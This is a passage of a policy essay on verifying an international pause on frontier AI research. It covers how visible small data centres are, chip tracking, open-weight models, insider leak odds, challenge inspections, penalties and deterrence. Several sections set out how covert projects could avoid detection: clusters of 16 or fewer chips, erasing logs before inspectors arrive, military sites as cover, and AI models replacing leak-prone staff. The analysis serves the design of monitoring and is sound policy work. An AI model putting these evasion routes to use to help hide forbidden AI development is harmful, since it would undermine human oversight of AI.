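*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible data centres of different sizes are from outside. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so a large site needs a lot of cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers look odd on a building that small. These signs quickly become harder to see as sites get smaller. The last row of the table extends the paper's power figures to the MIRI draft's limit.

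| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer outside could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 16 kW | Almost nothing |

Electricity records have the same weakness, since millions of ordinary businesses use about 100 kW. In a test, one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip figure is based on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

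Sales records narrow the search for hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Those would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips each.

Keeping new chips from disappearing is easier, because few factories make them. Barnett suggests that governments limit direct purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing power instead, and require new chips to confirm their location to work. Neither measure affects chips already sold. Those will gradually wear out, but better training methods could more than make up for the loss. If each year a tenth of the hidden chips failed and training became three times as efficient, their effective computing power would still grow 2.7-fold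 a year.

Hidden clusters might also cooperate over the internet on a training run too large for any one of them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this rule would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model across hidden clusters. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one, so someone would very likely reveal it. This argument is convincing for a huge training run, but efficiency research can take place at one site.

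### Models that anyone can copy

Capable models are now easy to get. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports when a public closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

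For a covert project, whether an open-weight model is good enough at research matters more than whether it is the best available. The Auto-Research Arena included GPT-6 Astra but not Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points and GPT-6 Astra 53 on its general index. Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, the model that sped up participants' work in METR's pilot. General scores don't prove equal skill at research, but it would be surprising if Kimi could not run experiments like those in the Arena.

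The memory limit might incidentally keep the largest open-weight models off small clusters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) states that Kimi's predecessor had 2.8 trillion weights and that the new model is built on the same base. At half a byte per weight, those weights would take up 1,400 GB, just above the limit. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and would need only 550 GB. The limit would therefore inconvenience a covert project but still leave it with a capable model.

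Developers can weaken a particular skill in a model before releasing it. Maier describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working software attacks. A developer could try the same with AI research, but much of that skill is ordinary programming, which customers want. Anyone who has the weights may also be able to restore the skill by training the model further.

Some governments could steal better models. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. File size is not much of an obstacle, since Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about 1 TB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

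Deleting a model afterwards would not reassure anyone. Developers normally keep many copies on different chips during training and save many intermediate versions. Inspectors could watch a company erase a drive, but even an honest company could not prove that no other copy existed. The destruction of chemical weapons is easier to verify because nerve agent can't be copied like a file. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the chemical weapons treaty, completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control.

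A ban on releasing the weights of stronger models would still be useful, because covert projects would then have to start from models like Kimi and improve them with their own few chips, unless they could steal a better model.

### Is it already too late?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that restraint becomes much harder once a model that can automate AI research exists. Before then, governments can focus on large training runs and a fairly small number of experts. Afterwards, they also have to control every cluster that could run the model, and rules aimed at human researchers become much less effective. Barnett rates hidden hardware as difficult to reverse and the creation or release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse.

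Whether today's models have already reached this point depends partly on how one reads Barnett's definition, which covers any system that can "substantially aid" the development of a directly dangerous one. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, and Anthropic restricts customers' use of its models for AI development. This strongly suggests that today's models provide substantial aid. If this reading is right, governments have missed the chance to act before such models existed, and with Kimi they have probably missed the chance to keep them out of circulation.

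On the other reading, a model counts only if it can keep research going mostly by itself. Current agents do this poorly, judging by the Arena's hour-long runs and METR's NanoGPT experiment. A covert project would also lack the leading researchers and vast numbers of chips that agents work with at Anthropic. Barnett himself would let people keep using existing systems. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through inference, but models have improved a great deal since then.

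The first reading fits the definition's wording better, but the second is probably a better guide to what a hidden group could do this year. Such a group could use Kimi to do most of the coding and testing, but it would still want someone who could tell a real improvement from one that works only in small runs. Existing models therefore make a covert project much cheaper but do not guarantee its success.

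Barnett also warns that there may be no clear sign when governments pass a point of no return, and recommends acting early. That advice would have applied just as well in any earlier year, and it gives little help in deciding how much to sacrifice now. It is more persuasive for preparations that require little sacrifice, such as tracking chips, than for a full ban.

### Fewer people, fewer leaks

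Secret projects have traditionally needed a lot of staff, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project. According to the article, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. Soviet spies worked inside the project.

Missing experts can reveal a secret research project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. AI research has a similarly small group of experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Colleagues would notice if 50 of those people quietly left their jobs, but nobody would notice if a secret project instead ran 50 more copies of an AI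 model such as Kimi.

A simple model shows how much the number of insiders matters. Suppose each one has a probability q of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others. With n insiders, the chance that at least one does so within t years is

**1 − (1 − q)^(n × t)**

The table uses an invented q of 1%.

| Insiders | Chance of exposure in one year | In three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
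| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 3% | 9% |

The value of q varies greatly between countries. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and broke a treaty that took effect in 1975. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax leak in 1979, but they didn't get a detailed account from a senior insider until Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. If q had been 1%, going that long without such an account would have been practically impossible. A police state can evidently keep a very large project secret for years, so it gains less from replacing staff with AI. Replacing staff matters more in open countries, where a project of 100 people would probably leak and a project of three might not. A small project can also choose the people it trusts most, which lowers q as well as n.

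In the final stage of this change, as Scher describes it, AI can do the research by itself, so a covert project still needs chips but no longer needs experts. Someone would have to buy and maintain the chips, but that person would need no rare skills and might not know what the chips are doing.

### Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers

Scher and colleagues propose that governments protect anyone who reports a hidden cluster or forbidden research. Their draft cancels secrecy clauses that would prevent such reports, forbids retaliation, and offers asylum to those who report and their families. Scher also suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for people who report financial fraud. The commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

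That program has a good record, but it operates within one country and pays rewards from fines that a court can enforce. A secret state project would generate no fine, so other governments would have to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some would see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

Asylum has closer precedents. A 1949 US law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, offers informants no comparable protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

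Insiders can reveal what inspections miss, but they may come forward late, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2016 outsiders thought inspectors had overseen the elimination of its declared programme, according to SIPRI. In August 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, some of its former chemical weapons experts described a location with undeclared items that had not come to light in twelve years of membership. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff visited the site after receiving the necessary safety information in January, and that some of the items might count as chemical weapons.

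### Intelligence and interviews

Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 relied on each side monitoring the other with satellites and other technical intelligence, and forbade interference with that monitoring. This worked well for missile silos, which are large and fixed, and for missile submarines, which each side could count in satellite images of shipyards and ports. Intelligence has been less reliable for weapons programmes hidden indoors. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA uncover Iran's undeclared enrichment of uranium, but in 2002 American and British agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A false accusation about AI research would be easier to make, because the evidence could be a few chips in an ordinary office.

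Financial records may help find larger projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tracking money and purchases as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. But a $500,000 cluster is a small purchase for a government or a rich individual, and a project might use chips it already owns.

Agencies could also read what researchers publish, as the IAEA does with nuclear science. This would catch people who break the rules openly, for example because they consider the rules illegitimate. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as a covert project and offer work to researchers or try to rent chips. Police already use stings against drug dealers and terrorists. Stings could make people wary of joining strangers, though a group of old friends that owns its chips would have little need to recruit anyone.

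Interviews have a firm legal basis. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit, and the IAEA also interviews operators. The staffing needs are manageable too. If each interview took half a day, about a dozen interviewers working 220 days a year could see all 5,000 leading researchers annually. Covering the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences would take about 160 interviewers. But Scher and colleagues would let a researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, and someone who works on a secret state project is unlikely to reveal it while that state is watching. The CIA and the National Security Agency use lie detectors on their own staff, but scientists haven't established that these are reliable.

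### Inspections at short notice

Inspectors who suspect a site need to get inside before anyone can clear it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The treaty has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members, but according to Scher no country has ever used this right. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons still prepares for such inspections, and member states have asked its staff to improve their readiness (OPCW, 2025).

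Routine inspections have a much better record than challenge inspections. Under New START, American and Russian teams made more than 300 inspections of each other's nuclear sites to check what each side had declared. A challenge inspection amounts to a public accusation of cheating, so governments may hesitate to request one if they could be wrong or if they expect a demand for an inspection in return.

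The MIRI draft copies the idea and sets a 24-hour deadline for access. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country, which would be far too few for a random search. If a country had 5,000 buildings that might hold a small cluster, each would have a 0.4% chance of a visit each year, so inspectors would need a good tip to choose the right one.

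A more serious problem is that the draft requires its Executive Council to approve inspections by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. The draft also gives both countries independent verification programmes, but these can't get inspectors into a building that the host government wants to keep closed. The draft would be stronger if the council could stop an inspection only by a large majority, though perhaps neither country would then sign it.

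Even if inspectors reached a lawful cluster of 16 chips, they might not be able to tell whether it had been used for forbidden research, because the hardware looks the same either way. They would need the code, the logs or a witness, and 24 hours is plenty of time to erase files. But at a larger unregistered site, the chips themselves would prove a violation.

Inspections could also expose military secrets. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, argues that each additional check may reveal something strategically valuable, while limits on what inspectors may see leave doubts about compliance. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites. This might persuade armed forces to accept monitoring, but it would also make a military data centre an attractive place for forbidden research.

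### Unexplained gains in released models

If training compute and research are both restricted, models should stop improving. Authorities could test each new model and investigate its developer if the model did much better than expected. Scher and colleagues compare this testing to START I, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. The exchange gave each side evidence about the other's missiles without access to the designs.

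But each country could also see the other's missile launches from outside, so neither could easily conceal a test. A covert AI project, by contrast, can keep its model secret, so outsiders can't test it. Unexpected gains in capability can also have innocent causes. Weco AI's research agent improved considerably through changes to its software, and a new way of prompting can make an old model do better. Researchers still can't predict accurately how capable a model will be from the resources that went into it. A surprising score would therefore be a good reason to ask questions, but it would be weak evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

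Such tests work best on companies, because a company that breaks the rules usually does so to sell something. If it used a forbidden method to make a better product, customers and competitors would notice the improvement too.

### Who would break the rules?

Scher considers three possible violators, which differ in what they could achieve and in what might expose them.

| | Secret state project | Known AI company | Small independent group |
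|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chips | Possibly thousands | Few, compared with its registered chips | Probably 16 or fewer |
| Models | Open-weight or stolen | Its own | Open-weight |
| Staff | Trusted and closely watched | Many, free to leave | A few friends or colleagues |
| Most likely to expose it | Defectors and spies | Employees, auditors and its own products | Its own publications, or an informant |
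| Effect of criminal law | Weak | Strong | Moderate |

A state project is the most dangerous and the hardest to stop. The government could shield it from police, house it at a military site and supply it with stolen models. A company has more expertise, but it also has offices and investors, and thousands of employees who could report it. A company that wanted to cheat would probably find it easier to hide forbidden research among legitimate work on its registered chips than to set up a secret site.

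Scher expects independent groups to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a completely different approach to AI. They could do more now that agents can run their experiments. They would have too little computing power to train a leading model, but they could publish a method that helps everyone else. Once it was online, any government or company could read it, even if the group was arrested. Reviews of training on registered chips could stop companies from using the method on those chips, but they couldn't stop a state from using it on hidden ones.

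### How much would criminal penalties help?

Most AI researchers want legal jobs and large computing budgets. Scher estimates that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to about 1% to 10% of its former level, because people and companies mostly obey the law, fear of getting caught deters many of the others, and investors would withdraw. The figure isn't based on data about AI researchers. Scher calls it speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

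Suppose the estimate is right and algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the next threefold gain would take 10 to 100 years. Progress might well slow less than that, because large fields duplicate a lot of work and the people who continued might be unusually able. If the pace fell only with the square root of effort, a threefold gain would take about 3 to 10 years. AI agents could shorten this further by making the remaining researchers more productive, although they couldn't supply the missing chips.

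Penalties could therefore greatly delay forbidden research even if inspectors rarely found a small cluster. They would most affect companies, which do most of the work today. But they would do little to stop a state project, since a government that ordered the research would not prosecute it. If the remaining 1% to 10% of research were mostly secret state work, the most dangerous research would continue despite the large average reduction.

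Governments could also make compliance more attractive. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. MIRI proposes similar funded jobs for former AI developers, partly so that countries outside the agreement would have to pay more to hire them. This would work less well as AI replaced the experts, because those countries would no longer need to hire them.

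### Sanctions and deterrence between states

Domestic law can't restrain a government that wants to cheat, so other governments would have to deter it. Let p be the chance that they catch a project, L the loss they would then impose, and G the gain to the cheating country if they never find it. In this simple model, cheating is a bad bet if

**p × L > (1 − p) × G**

If a violator would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by going undetected, the chance of detection must exceed 50% to deter it. If the loss is nine times the gain, the chance only has to exceed 10%. Severe penalties can therefore partly make up for weak detection.

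The gain from secret research depends on what leaders believe about AI. Leaders who share MIRI's view that superintelligence would kill everyone would see no gain from building it first. Leaders who expect it to bring lasting military dominance might accept almost any penalty to build it. Scher and colleagues therefore rely heavily on governments coming to agree with them about the danger. Sharing that view would also make minor cheating less attractive to a government, but it wouldn't reassure one that suspects its rival of holding the opposite view.

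Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would first respond to a forbidden project by demanding more monitoring and the surrender of chips, and by imposing trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the site. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate against a justified attack, and the Executive Council would review the attack. A country that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, surrender or disable its large clusters, and remain subject to the same measures. Members would get access to chips and computing power, which MIRI hopes would persuade most countries to join.

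Past efforts to stop weapons programmes have had mixed results. Sanctions on North Korea did not make it give up its nuclear weapons. Sanctions on Iran helped produce a 2015 agreement to limit its nuclear programme, but Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, eight years after it joined.

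None of these cases involved an attack on a major nuclear power. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, or China bombed an American one, there would very likely be a grave risk of war. Deterrence between the two countries would probably depend on sanctions, cyberattacks and, above all, the threat to resume AI development. That threat is credible, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

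The threat of a military strike would also deter a small AI project less than a uranium enrichment plant. An enrichment plant takes years to build, and bombing can set it back by years. A small AI project can replace its chips for about $500,000 if it can find a seller, and it can keep copies of its models and results elsewhere. Other governments could punish the state responsible, but they could not be sure of destroying the knowledge it had gained.
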